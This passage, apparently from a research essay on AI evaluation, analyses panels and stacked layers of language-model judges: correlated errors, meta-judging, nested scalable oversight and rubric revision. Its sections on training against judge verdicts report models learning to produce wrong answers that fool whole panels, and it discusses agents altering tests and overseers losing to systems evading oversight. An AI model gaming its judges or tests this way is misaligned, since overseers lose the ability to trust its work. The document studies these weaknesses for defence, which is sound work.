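| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
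| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |

The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. On MNLI it was clearly better than its average member, which was right about 68% of the time, but hardly better than its best. On the other two datasets it did worse than its best member. But finding the best judge requires some correct answers to check against, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for a developer who has none.

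Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they would have been from independent judges, who would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and only 90.9% of those answers were right. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the same problem in fact-checking, where judges miss the same false claims. It identifies approvals with a high risk of shared error and sends them for checking against sources.

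Some of the shared errors may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately included many questions that divide people. All nine judges missed the "correct" label on 51 MNLI questions, but on 22 of these, fewer than half of the people had chosen that label. Ambiguity cannot explain most of the correlation, though. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. It was worth 1.99 on RewardBench, where each pair of answers has a fixed label for the better one.

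Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent of one another. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Using one judge from each developer did not help either, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.603. Removing any one of six judges made the panel slightly more accurate. Among more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, the best method that worked reliably closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction.

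Human panels seemed to do better, with ten people giving an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But Kohli had only the totals for each question, so drew the ten labels at random from them. This method would miss any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes, so the human figures are probably too high.

### Newer judges share more of their mistakes

Kohli's models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors are much better. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that better judges were less independent. They first tested ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, on RewardBench questions. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, which makes the ten worth 3.51 independent votes. They then tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 of the questions. Each was right 91% to 93% of the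 time, but the correlation among their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent votes.

A likely explanation is that strong models fail mainly on the same hard questions. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by the small models' mistakes, and the correlation among the strong models hardly changed. This does not rule out the explanation, because different questions may be hard for strong models than for small ones.

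The effective number doesn't measure the judges' accuracy, so a panel with a higher effective number can be less accurate. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority vote's accuracy on RewardBench from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three strong judges, with an effective number of only 1.41, reached 93.3%.

The effective number can rise while a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues created a set of cases in which the order of the answers fooled one group of judges. They did this by reversing the reference labels on pairs where this group already favoured the wrong side. As the share of reversed labels grew to 20%, the effective number calculated from the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority was wrong more often. The fooled judges disagreed with the others, which made the panel look diverse. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*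 (2026) makes the related criticism that an average over all cases does not show where one more check could change the verdict, which depends on how close the vote is.

The measure is more useful as a warning against counting votes as separate pieces of evidence. In one part of the study, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. They found a significant preference in 79% of the samples when they treated every vote as a separate observation, but in 52% when they counted each pair once, however many judges had voted on it.

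### When a panel beats its best member

A panel beats its best member only if the other judges correct that member's mistakes more often than they overrule its right answers. On SNLI, Kohli's panel outvoted Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and lost 6.5 points as a result. The literature on jury theorems also shows that adding less competent voters can make a group less reliable.

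In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) report a panel that did beat all its members, with an accuracy of about 95% compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. At Amazon, they created 21 judges by giving seven models from different developers three prompts each. The judges checked 12,726 product descriptions and decided whether each one supported a claim about the product, contradicted it or left it open. For example, a description of a laptop stand with a "silver finish" supports the claim that it is silver, contradicts the claim that it is black, and leaves its weight open. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

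The effective number was much the same in both experiments, so it cannot explain the different outcomes. Higher accuracy explains part of the difference. The average Amazon judge was right 88% of the time, so a judge that made a mistake was usually in the minority. On MNLI, where average accuracy was 68%, the majority was often wrong too. But the judges in Kohli's experiment were also accurate on AlphaNLI and RewardBench, and the best judge still beat the panel there.

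How the correct answers were chosen probably matters more. Each Amazon product came with a label from the program that had generated its description. When the panel's majority agreed with this label, as it did for 88.9% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label without human review. The panel was therefore right by definition on those products, and any dissenting judge was wrong. An expert settled the other 1,416 cases and sided with the panel in 786 (56%). These cases were probably harder than most, since the panel and the program had disagreed on them.

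The researchers acknowledged this problem and measured it. An expert reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, none of them among the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed. From this they estimated that about 2.4% of the accepted labels were wrong, or 2.1% of all the products. Correcting for this would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best judge's true accuracy could be between 90% and 94%, depending on whether it made the same mistakes as the majority or was right to dissent. The panel was almost certainly better than a typical member, but its lead over the best one is uncertain.

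The Amazon results are better evidence about how to compose a panel. Three prompts for one model averaged 89.9% accuracy, while one prompt for each of three models averaged 91.8%. Errors were also less correlated between different models (0.34 on average) than between prompts for the same model (0.53). A developer who can run only a few judges should therefore vary the model before the prompt.

### Programs that failed together

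Software engineers faced the same question decades earlier. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the combined system can be far more reliable than any one of them. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in the method now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

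In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers accepted each program only after it had passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

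Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 130 tests.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For instance, more than one student forgot that points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding. The students came from different universities and backgrounds, but they found the same parts of the problem difficult. The researchers cautioned that they had tested only one small programming task, and that a voting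 system might still be reliable enough if its designers allowed for shared failures.

They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. A panel of AI judges usually has no such advantage, because every judge receives the same imperfect rubric. If Jᵢ(x) is the score from judge i, the panel's average error is again a reading error plus a rubric error:

(1/n) Σ (Jᵢ(x) − S(x)) + (S(x) − I(x))

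More judges can reduce the error from misreading the rubric, to the extent that they misread it in different ways. Errors in the rubric itself remain regardless of the number of judges. If the rubric says that any change to a test is a violation, a larger panel that reads it literally will reject the useful correction to the shipping price more consistently.

### What no vote can reject

The shared faults in the anti-missile programs were accidental, but optimisation pressure can produce shared errors systematically, because it favours any answer that gets past the whole panel. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model learned from the verdicts of a judge that had no access to the right answers. On school mathematics problems, the judge approved more of the model's answers after training, but no more of them were right. Judges from other developers, which had played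 no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers.

Requiring agreement from three different models did not solve the problem. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, which had no influence on the reward, also accepted more of them.

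Zhou explains this with a short proof. Let s be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i accepts it. Suppose that qᵢ(s) never falls as s rises, and that once s is fixed, the judges vote independently. Now take any voting rule that *rises with the votes*: switching a vote from "reject" to "accept" can never switch the panel's decision from "accept" to "reject", and the panel accepts whatever all its members accept. Majority vote, unanimity and weighted votes with positive weights all have this property. The probability h(s) that the panel accepts the wrong answer then satisfies

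h(s) ≥ q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₙ(s)

The right-hand side is the probability that every judge accepts, in which case the panel must accept too. If each of three judges accepts a very plausible wrong answer with probability 0.95, the panel accepts it with probability 0.86 even if acceptance must be unanimous, and with probability 0.99 by majority vote. As each judge's probability of accepting approaches 1, so does the panel's, whatever the voting rule.

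The panel also becomes easier to fool as plausibility increases. Suppose each judge has a random threshold between 0 and 1 and accepts when qᵢ(s) is at least that high. Raising s can then change votes only from "reject" to "accept". If the voting rule never turns an acceptance into a rejection because more judges accept, the panel's decision can also change only from "reject" to "accept".

The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same signal. Real judges may not, and the measured correlations between the three judges' acceptances of wrong answers were only 0.29 to 0.38. In one run, the strict panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Independent judges with the same individual rates would have accepted 47%, so most of the damage came from each judge being easy to fool. The proposition explains why adding more judges that respond to plausibility is a poor defence,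 but a judge that checks something else can still reject what the others accept.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou found a way to get such a check from the same judge. Telling the judge to solve the problem independently before grading had little effect, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the judge instead had to write down its own answer before comparing, and accept the model's answer only if the two matched, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could still see the model's answer. The judge had been able to solve these problems all along, but seeing a finished answer had made it more likely to approve.

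The repair works because a wrong answer can now pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The judge therefore cannot accept a larger share of wrong answers than its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. In a version where the judge never saw the model's answer, it also accepted 97% of the right answers. When Zhou used this version's verdicts as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during the checks, so training had not taught the model to fool it.

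The repair changed two things at once. The judge committed to an answer, and a comparison of two answers replaced its overall verdict. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed. The comparison is simple only because a school mathematics problem has a single number as its answer.

The results were weaker for computer programs, which can be correct in many ways. A judge chose the best of 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou compared the share of chosen programs that the judge accepted with the share that passed hidden tests. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the difference fell from 38 percentage points to 23 when the judge first worked out its own solution. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it rose from 59 points to 64, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong.

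Having judges commit to an answer before they see the proposed one does not make them independent of each other. Kohli's judges on MNLI and SNLI gave their own answers without seeing a proposed one, and nine of them were still equivalent to about two independent votes. Committing first keeps a judge from being swayed by the answer it is grading, but the judge can still share a misconception with other judges or with the model that wrote the answer.

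### Panels and questions of intent

A judge could commit to answers to some questions about intent before reading the code. For the shipping program, it could use the price list to work out the price of shipping a parcel that is not in the tests. If the program then returned a different price, the judge would have good evidence against the hard-coded version, however convincing the code looked.

It is harder to use this method to judge whether an agent should have corrected a test. A judge could write in advance that the developer would accept a correction if the price was plainly wrong and the agent reported the change, but it would still have to decide whether the price was plainly wrong and the report clear enough. These are judgements of meaning, so a plausible explanation from the agent could sway them. Requiring an exact match would avoid that, but would reject good work that the judge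 had not anticipated. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future research and suggests that judges might commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead. A rubric written in advance could not be changed to fit the agent's answer, but it would have its own specification gap.

Committing first would not help with the hidden contract. A judge that worked out the price in advance would get the list price, which the third agent also put in the test, so the judge would approve the change. Zhou's limit still holds, but it offers no protection here because the judge's error rate on this kind of case is 100%.

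Condorcet's theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, and questions of intent may not have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this answer need not be an objective moral truth. It can come from a standard that people constructed before the decision. A developer's settled wishes are enough, even if no judge knows them. But if the developer has never chosen between two conflicting aims, as with Hart's electric toy car, a majority of judges cannot be more likely to be right than one judge.

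When the intent is settled, a panel gains more from a judge with different information than from another judge with the same information. Suppose one of three judges can read the developer's email and finds the contract. In a majority vote, the other two would still approve the wrong price. The developer could give the informed judge a veto, but then that judge's mistakes would block good work. Having that judge show the contract to the others before they vote would usually be better.

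## Judges checking judges

Judges can also work in layers, as in the regress argument, with each one reviewing the verdict of the one below instead of voting alongside it. Whether another layer helps depends mostly on what information it has, as two simple models show.

### Layers that see only a report

Suppose a judge examines a case and gives a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", which is wrong 10% of the time. The next layer sees this verdict but not the case, and 10% of the time it passes on the opposite verdict by mistake. Every later layer does the same with the verdict below it. Let aₙ be the chance that the verdict of layer n matches the intent. Layer n + 1 matches the intent if it repeats a right verdict or reverses a wrong one, so

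aₙ₊₁ = 0.9aₙ + 0.1(1 − aₙ) = 0.1 + 0.8aₙ

Starting from a₁ = 0.9, this gives

aₙ = (1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2

| Layers | Final verdict matches the intent | Information about the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 82.0% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 75.6% | 0.20 bits |
| 5 | 66.4% | 0.08 bits |
| No limit | 50.0% | 0 bits |

The last column assumes that half of all cases are acceptable, so deciding whether a case is acceptable takes one bit of information. The first judge supplies about half of that, and a stack of five layers supplies less than a tenth. Each layer is as reliable as the first judge, but their mistakes accumulate.

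A better model in the upper layers could slow this loss but not reverse it. The reason is the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Let V be the right verdict on a case, R₁ the first judge's report, and R₂ a report that a second layer writes from R₁ alone. If info(V; R) is the amount that a report R reveals about V, then

info(V; R₂) ≤ info(V; R₁)

Someone who has read R₁ learns nothing more about V from R₂, so the two reports together contain exactly as much information about V as R₁ alone. Together they must also contain at least as much as R₂ alone, so R₂ cannot contain more than R₁.

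The theorem limits what a report can reveal, which is not quite the same as limiting the accuracy of a verdict. Most judges also write an explanation, which may contain more information than the verdict. The judge that passed an irrelevant answer had written that the answer failed to address the question, so a meta-judge that read only this explanation could have failed the answer. A meta-judge also has general knowledge from training that the report leaves out, but this would not include the customer's contract in the shipping example.

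### Layers that examine the case again

Now suppose that every layer reads the original case, and that the stack flags a case if any layer does. Among 100 violations, the first judge misses 10. It misses 3 of these because it misreads the rubric in a way that every other layer shares. Each later layer catches 70% of whatever remains of the other 7. After n layers, the number of missed violations is

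3 + 7 × 0.3ⁿ⁻¹

Extra layers also raise more false alarms. If each layer wrongly flags 5% of acceptable cases, independently of the others, a stack of n layers wrongly flags 1 − 0.95ⁿ of them. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical 900 acceptable cases alongside the 100 violations.

| Layers | Violations missed | Acceptable cases flagged | New false alarms for each extra violation caught |
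|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0% | |
| 2 | 5.1 | 9.8% | 9 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 14.3% | 28 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 18.5% | 87 |

The second layer halves the misses, which may well be worth nine false alarms for each violation it catches. The fourth layer is hard to justify unless a missed violation is extremely harmful. Misses never fall below 3, however many layers are added, just as a shared error limits a panel's effective number of votes.

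A developer could cut the false alarms by letting later layers overturn flags as well as add them. Those layers would then overturn some correct flags too, as the meta-judge in the shipping example did.

So premise 4 of the regress argument, that an added evaluator works in the same way as the one below it, does not determine the size of the gap. The gap grows with each layer in the first model but shrinks towards a floor in the second.

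### Agreement on the wrong verdict

Near that floor, each new layer approves a larger share of the violations that earlier layers missed. The second layer approves 51% of those missed by the first judge, the third approves 71% of those missed by the first two, and the fourth approves 88% of those missed by the first three. After that, adding a layer changes almost no verdicts, and nearly every violation still getting through is one that no layer will ever catch. A developer might reasonably mistake these stable verdicts for correct ones.

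In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call this danger "meta-evaluation drift". A hierarchy of models that evaluate one another can become consistent while moving away from human judgments. They add that the hierarchy may amplify a preference the models share, such as favoring fluent writing over accurate writing. The evidence they cite is mostly about how unreliable single judges are, so it shows that the conditions for drift exist but not how far a hierarchy with many levels would drift.

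### Fading foundations

Philosophers have studied such chains to find out whether a belief can rest on an endless series of reasons. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that it could not. If each reason is only probable, he said, the probability of the belief is a product of infinitely many fractions and shrinks to zero, so the series must end in something certain.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, point out that this leaves out half of the calculation, because a belief can be true even if the reason for it is false. Let α be the probability of a claim q if the reason A is true, and β its probability if A is false. Then

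P(q) = αP(A) + β(1 − P(A)) = β + (α − β)P(A)

Lewis had dropped the term with β. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in 1948 and admitted it when Hans Reichenbach, another philosopher of probability, wrote to point it out, but Lewis did not concede.

If A has a reason of its own, the same formula applies to P(A), and so on down the chain. Each step multiplies the influence of the starting point by α − β. Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate this with a bacterium called Barbara. A bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if its mother did not. The chance that Barbara has the trait depends on her first ancestor as follows:

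| Generations in between | If the first ancestor had the trait | If the first ancestor lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 91.4% | 34.5% |
| 50 | 81.4% | 74.2% |
| 100 | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| No limit | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The chain settles at β / (1 − α + β), which is 0.8 here, whatever the first ancestor was like. For the stack of report-only layers, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, so the same formula gives 0.5.

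This result is good news for epistemologists because it means a belief can have a definite and even high probability without resting on anything certain. Nobody has to trace the belief's reasons to the end, because the distant reasons make almost no difference to its probability. Atkinson and Peijnenburg use the result to defend Peter Klein's view that people may stop giving reasons without having reached a foundation.

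The same result is bad news for a developer, because the starting point is the author's intent. Suppose layers of judges take the place of Barbara's ancestors, and each layer approves 99% of what the layer below approved and 4% of what it rejected. Neighbouring layers would agree closely. Yet a very tall stack would approve 80% of all cases, whether or not the author would have accepted them, because that figure depends only on the layers' two approval rates.

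Real stacks are short, so the problem is less serious than it is in the limit. At these rates, a two-layer stack still approves 98.1% of acceptable cases and only 7.8% of unacceptable ones. In exceptional chains, the starting point never loses all its influence, because the links become nearly perfect fast enough. If the error rate in the report-only stack were 10% in the first layer and then halved with every layer, accuracy would never fall below 82%.

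Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that a chain without a foundation can still be connected to the world through its conditional probabilities, since these can be measured. A laboratory, for example, can measure how often bacteria inherit a trait. A developer can likewise measure how faithfully one layer passes on another's verdict. But to measure how often the first judge matches the intent, the developer needs some verdicts from outside the stack.

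This fading does not occur if each layer examines the case directly, because the facts of the case are then introduced again at every level.

### Judges with and without the source

Experiments show that a judge can miss errors when it lacks the information needed to find them. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give the cost. The answer was fluent and suitably cautious, and a judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it found that one of them gave a range of prices per square foot.

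The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,100 claims people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag. Random guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document made far more difference than the price of the model, even though the most expensive of the three costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

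A meta-judge without the source could still look for contradictions within an answer. The researchers added this check to a judge that saw only the answers, and the share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, though it also raised fewer false alarms. Most of the errors contradicted the source, but the answers containing them were internally consistent.

The wrong kind of extra material can make a judge less accurate. When checking summaries of news articles, one judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.769 with the original article, but only 0.618 when it also had a good summary written by a person. It began to flag correct sentences, apparently because the human summary had left those points out. In a stack of judges, a layer may similarly receive a lower layer's idea of a good answer along with the case, and rely on that idea instead of the case.

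Every layer needs to see the case, but not necessarily all of it. In one test, a judge saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source and raised slightly more false alarms. The selection has to include the right sentences, though, because a layer cannot tell when a relevant passage has been left out.

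The data-processing inequality explains why a judge without the source is at a disadvantage, but it gives little idea of how large that disadvantage is. The researchers recorded their predictions before running most of the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested held as strongly as specified. The measured differences are better evidence than the wider theory of regulation behind many of the predictions.

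### Acting on a poorly informed judge

A wrong report does more damage when another system acts on it. In another part of the study, two small open models revised 1,080 of their own responses after feedback from a judge. The original requests contained constraints that a program could check, such as a length limit or a required keyword.

| What the model received before revising | Constraints met afterwards |
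|---|---|
| Feedback from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| Feedback from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed constraints | 90% |

The responses had met 84% of the constraints before any revision, so feedback from the judge without the instructions made them worse. The revising model had the instructions throughout and could have ignored bad advice. With no advice at all, it improved its work. Here an extra evaluator added no information and led a better-informed model to disregard information it already had.

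When a model was asked only to revise its response, it fixed 98 constraints and broke 56. With the uninformed judge's feedback, it fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as failures. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the model broke while changing something else. When the researchers repeated the process on a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

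Few developers would deliberately use a judge that sees neither the request nor its constraints, so the researchers also tested a more realistic case. The judge saw what the user wanted but not the constraints, as if the developer had put these in separate instructions. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points. Feedback from a judge without the necessary material also did harm when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

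The uninformed judge and the bare request to revise compared differently on other tasks. In question answering, accuracy fell from 77% to 73% with the uninformed judge and to 74% with the bare request, but the one-point gap between them is too small to mean much. On arithmetic problems, the bare request did much more harm, cutting accuracy from 88% to 69%, while the uninformed judge cut it to 85%. A model can check a length limit by rereading the instructions, but a vague request to revise a finished calculation seems to encourage it to change a correct answer.

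After Gemini's feedback on arithmetic, accuracy was slightly lower than before, at 86%, even though Gemini had seen the problems. Across these tasks, results depended most on how many of the judge's complaints were correct. A judge needed access to the case to make correct complaints, but access was not always enough.

### Meta-judges in practice

Most meta-judges do have access to the case. In their survey of meta-judging, Silva and colleagues describe the usual input as the original prompt, the model's answers and the judge's evaluation. The second of the two layer models is therefore closer to current practice, and under its assumptions a meta-judge should help up to a point.

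The largest direct gain in the survey comes from Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*. They used 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, each with a known better answer. A judge chose the answer it rated better in each pair and explained why. Meta-judges then scored the verdict and the explanation on seven criteria, including accuracy, logic and fairness. The researchers kept only verdicts that scored above 4.5 out of 5.

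| Judge | Meta-judge | All verdicts correct | Kept verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Several models together | 61.7% | About 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 50.3% | 67.8% |

*When a model checked its own verdicts, it used a simpler rubric of one sentence.*

Llama's verdicts were no better than chance. Llama could not identify which of them were right, but GPT-4o could to some extent. The comparison does not show whether the extra layer was useful in itself, because a developer with access to GPT-4o could have asked it to judge the answers directly. When GPT-4o-mini checked its own verdicts, the share that were correct rose from 62% to 74% for questions about knowledge but fell from 79% to 71% in mathematics.

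These gains come from discarding doubtful verdicts rather than correcting them. A filter that kept only ten easy cases could score 100% and leave the developer with no verdict on the other 340. Discarding is still useful if someone else can decide the discarded cases, or if the developer only needs a set of reliable examples.

Getting a corrected verdict seems to be harder. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested six models on reviewing their own first verdicts, with three different prompts for the original judgement. Nearly all the combinations of model and prompt did worse after the review. The average loss for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash was only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5 7B, one of the smaller models, often failed to give its answer in the right format because the second task was more complicated. The two studies are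 compatible, since a model may be able to tell, to some extent, which of its verdicts are unreliable without knowing how to improve them. Both used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better reviewers.

Other work in the survey uses meta-judging to produce training data. In Meta-Rewarding, one model writes answers, judges them, and then compares its own judgements to decide which to learn from. The method raised a small Llama model's win rate from 22.9% to 39.4% on one test of general helpfulness, and from 20.6% to 29.1% on a harder one. The model's judging also improved at first. But the meta-judge kept favouring judgements based on the order in which it saw them, despite attempts to correct for this, and by the third round this bias was preventing further gains. The judge also gave high scores too readily, which made good and bad answers harder to tell apart.

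Another study in the survey tested whether a meta-judge could reduce the biases of the judges below it. Larger and more varied groups of judges made the result less sensitive to the order of the answers. Adding a judge without the bias had little effect unless the meta-judge could recognise that judge and give it more weight.

Silva and colleagues conclude that multiple layers of language models have "limited value", because the models have similar biases and meta-judging mostly tests consistency instead of truth. The point about biases fits the floor in the second layer model. Their conclusion is more a judgement about the field than a measured result, though, since the main studies they review each add only one level of meta-judging. How quickly the benefit runs out with three or four levels is still largely unknown.

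### Nested oversight

Some researchers hope to use layers of judges to supervise AI systems more capable than any that people can check directly. A trusted model would oversee a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeded, the stronger model would become trusted and oversee an even stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight.

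Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This kind of product is appropriate here, though Lewis was wrong to apply it to beliefs. In the stack of report-only layers, a second mistake can undo the first. Five such layers all avoid mistakes only 59% of the time, and the rest of their 66.4% accuracy comes from pairs of mistakes that cancel out. An overseer that has wrongly trusted a dangerous system cannot count on a second mistake to correct the first.

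Adding steps makes each one smaller and safer but creates more chances to fail. To find the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues try every number from 1 to 20. For each, they divide the total difference in ability into equal steps, estimate the chance of success at each step, and multiply the chances, then compare the results. They estimate the chances with Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds.

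For example, suppose that the final system is 800 points more capable than the first trusted model. Suppose also that overseeing is easier than evading oversight, so that an overseer has an advantage of 400 points against a system of equal ability. The chance of success at each step is then

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((800/n − 400)/400))

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
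|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps work best in this example, but they still fail two times out of three. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would be best, because even the smallest step would succeed less than half the time.

Engels and colleagues also estimated the chances from games between real language models. In one, two models argued for opposite answers to a question and a weaker model decided which was right. For a difference of 400 points, the judge's success rate was 51.7% with the best number of steps. A judge choosing at random would be right half the time, so this is almost no protection.

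The estimate also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues measured single steps and multiplied the results. They acknowledge that one step may affect the next, which could make errors larger or smaller. For instance, if an overseer trained its successor to share one of its blind spots, the successor's chance of success would be lower than a test of that step alone would suggest.

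## Rewriting the rubric and retraining the judge

A developer can run a judge, find some of its mistakes, rewrite the rubric or retrain the model, and use the corrected judge in the next round. Each new version still has the errors that nobody found in the previous one, and the correction may introduce new ones.

### A model of repeated correction

Let e be the share of cases in which the current judge departs from the intent. Suppose that a share λ of this error survives the next correction, and that the correction adds new error δ. Then

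e(next) = λe + δ

If λ is below 1, the error settles at the level where each round removes as much as it adds:

e = δ / (1 − λ)

For example, if half the old error survives and each round adds 2 percentage points, the error settles at 4%.

| Surviving share λ | Error at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 12% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
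| 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | Grows by 2 points a round |
| 1.2 | 2% | 4.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% | Grows faster each round |

The top two rows describe the same procedure, which greatly improves a poor judge but makes a good one worse. A developer whose judge already works well may therefore harm it by continuing to revise it.

The surviving share λ is low when the developer finds most of the errors and each repair covers every case of the same kind. It approaches 1 when whoever looks for errors has the same blind spots as the judge. It can exceed 1 if a correction spreads an error to new cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how this happened to an AI system that reviewed contracts. A software bug had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge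 relied on the label and marked the report as a mistake. An automated optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions. A rubric rewritten to fit that label would have spread the error in the same way.

The corrections themselves introduce new error, δ. A new criterion has its own specification gap and may change how the judge interprets other criteria. Smaller revisions, checked against cases the judge used to get right, should keep δ low.

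This equation is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. In practice, both λ and δ would change from round to round, if only because the easiest errors to find tend to be removed first.

### Six rounds with one judge

Wahi also reports an attempt to improve a judge that rated the quality of code from 1 to 5. The judge was too generous. It gave 4 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it used, which a human expert had given 1. Over six rounds, Wahi revised the judge's prompt and compared its scores with reference scores for 54 directories of code:

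| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact agreement | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | A cap on scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | A cap for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

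None of the changes in rounds 2 to 5 raised exact agreement above its original level. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording and only reversed the order of the output, so that the explanation came before the score. In this order the explanation can still change the score, whereas a judge that scores first may use the explanation to justify the score it has already given.

Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore a rubric's text but not a required order of output. This fits the earlier distinction between rubric error and reading error, since a clearer rule does little for a judge that misapplies it. The evidence is limited, though, because exact matches rose by only three directories over the original rubric, from 25 to 28, and Wahi ran each version once. Rerunning an unchanged test typically moved results by up to one case.

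Most of the reference scores also came from a model. Senior engineers scored 15 directories. Wahi then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39. The table therefore mainly shows how closely one model's scores matched another's.

A judge tuned on 15 directories reached 80% agreement on them but only 51.9% on all 54. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. The description suggests that the 15 were the ones engineers had scored. If so, the judge matched about 12 of those and only 16 of the other 39 (41%), and some of the drop could come from the change of labeller. Whatever the cause, the developer would have greatly overestimated the judge's agreement from the tuning cases alone.

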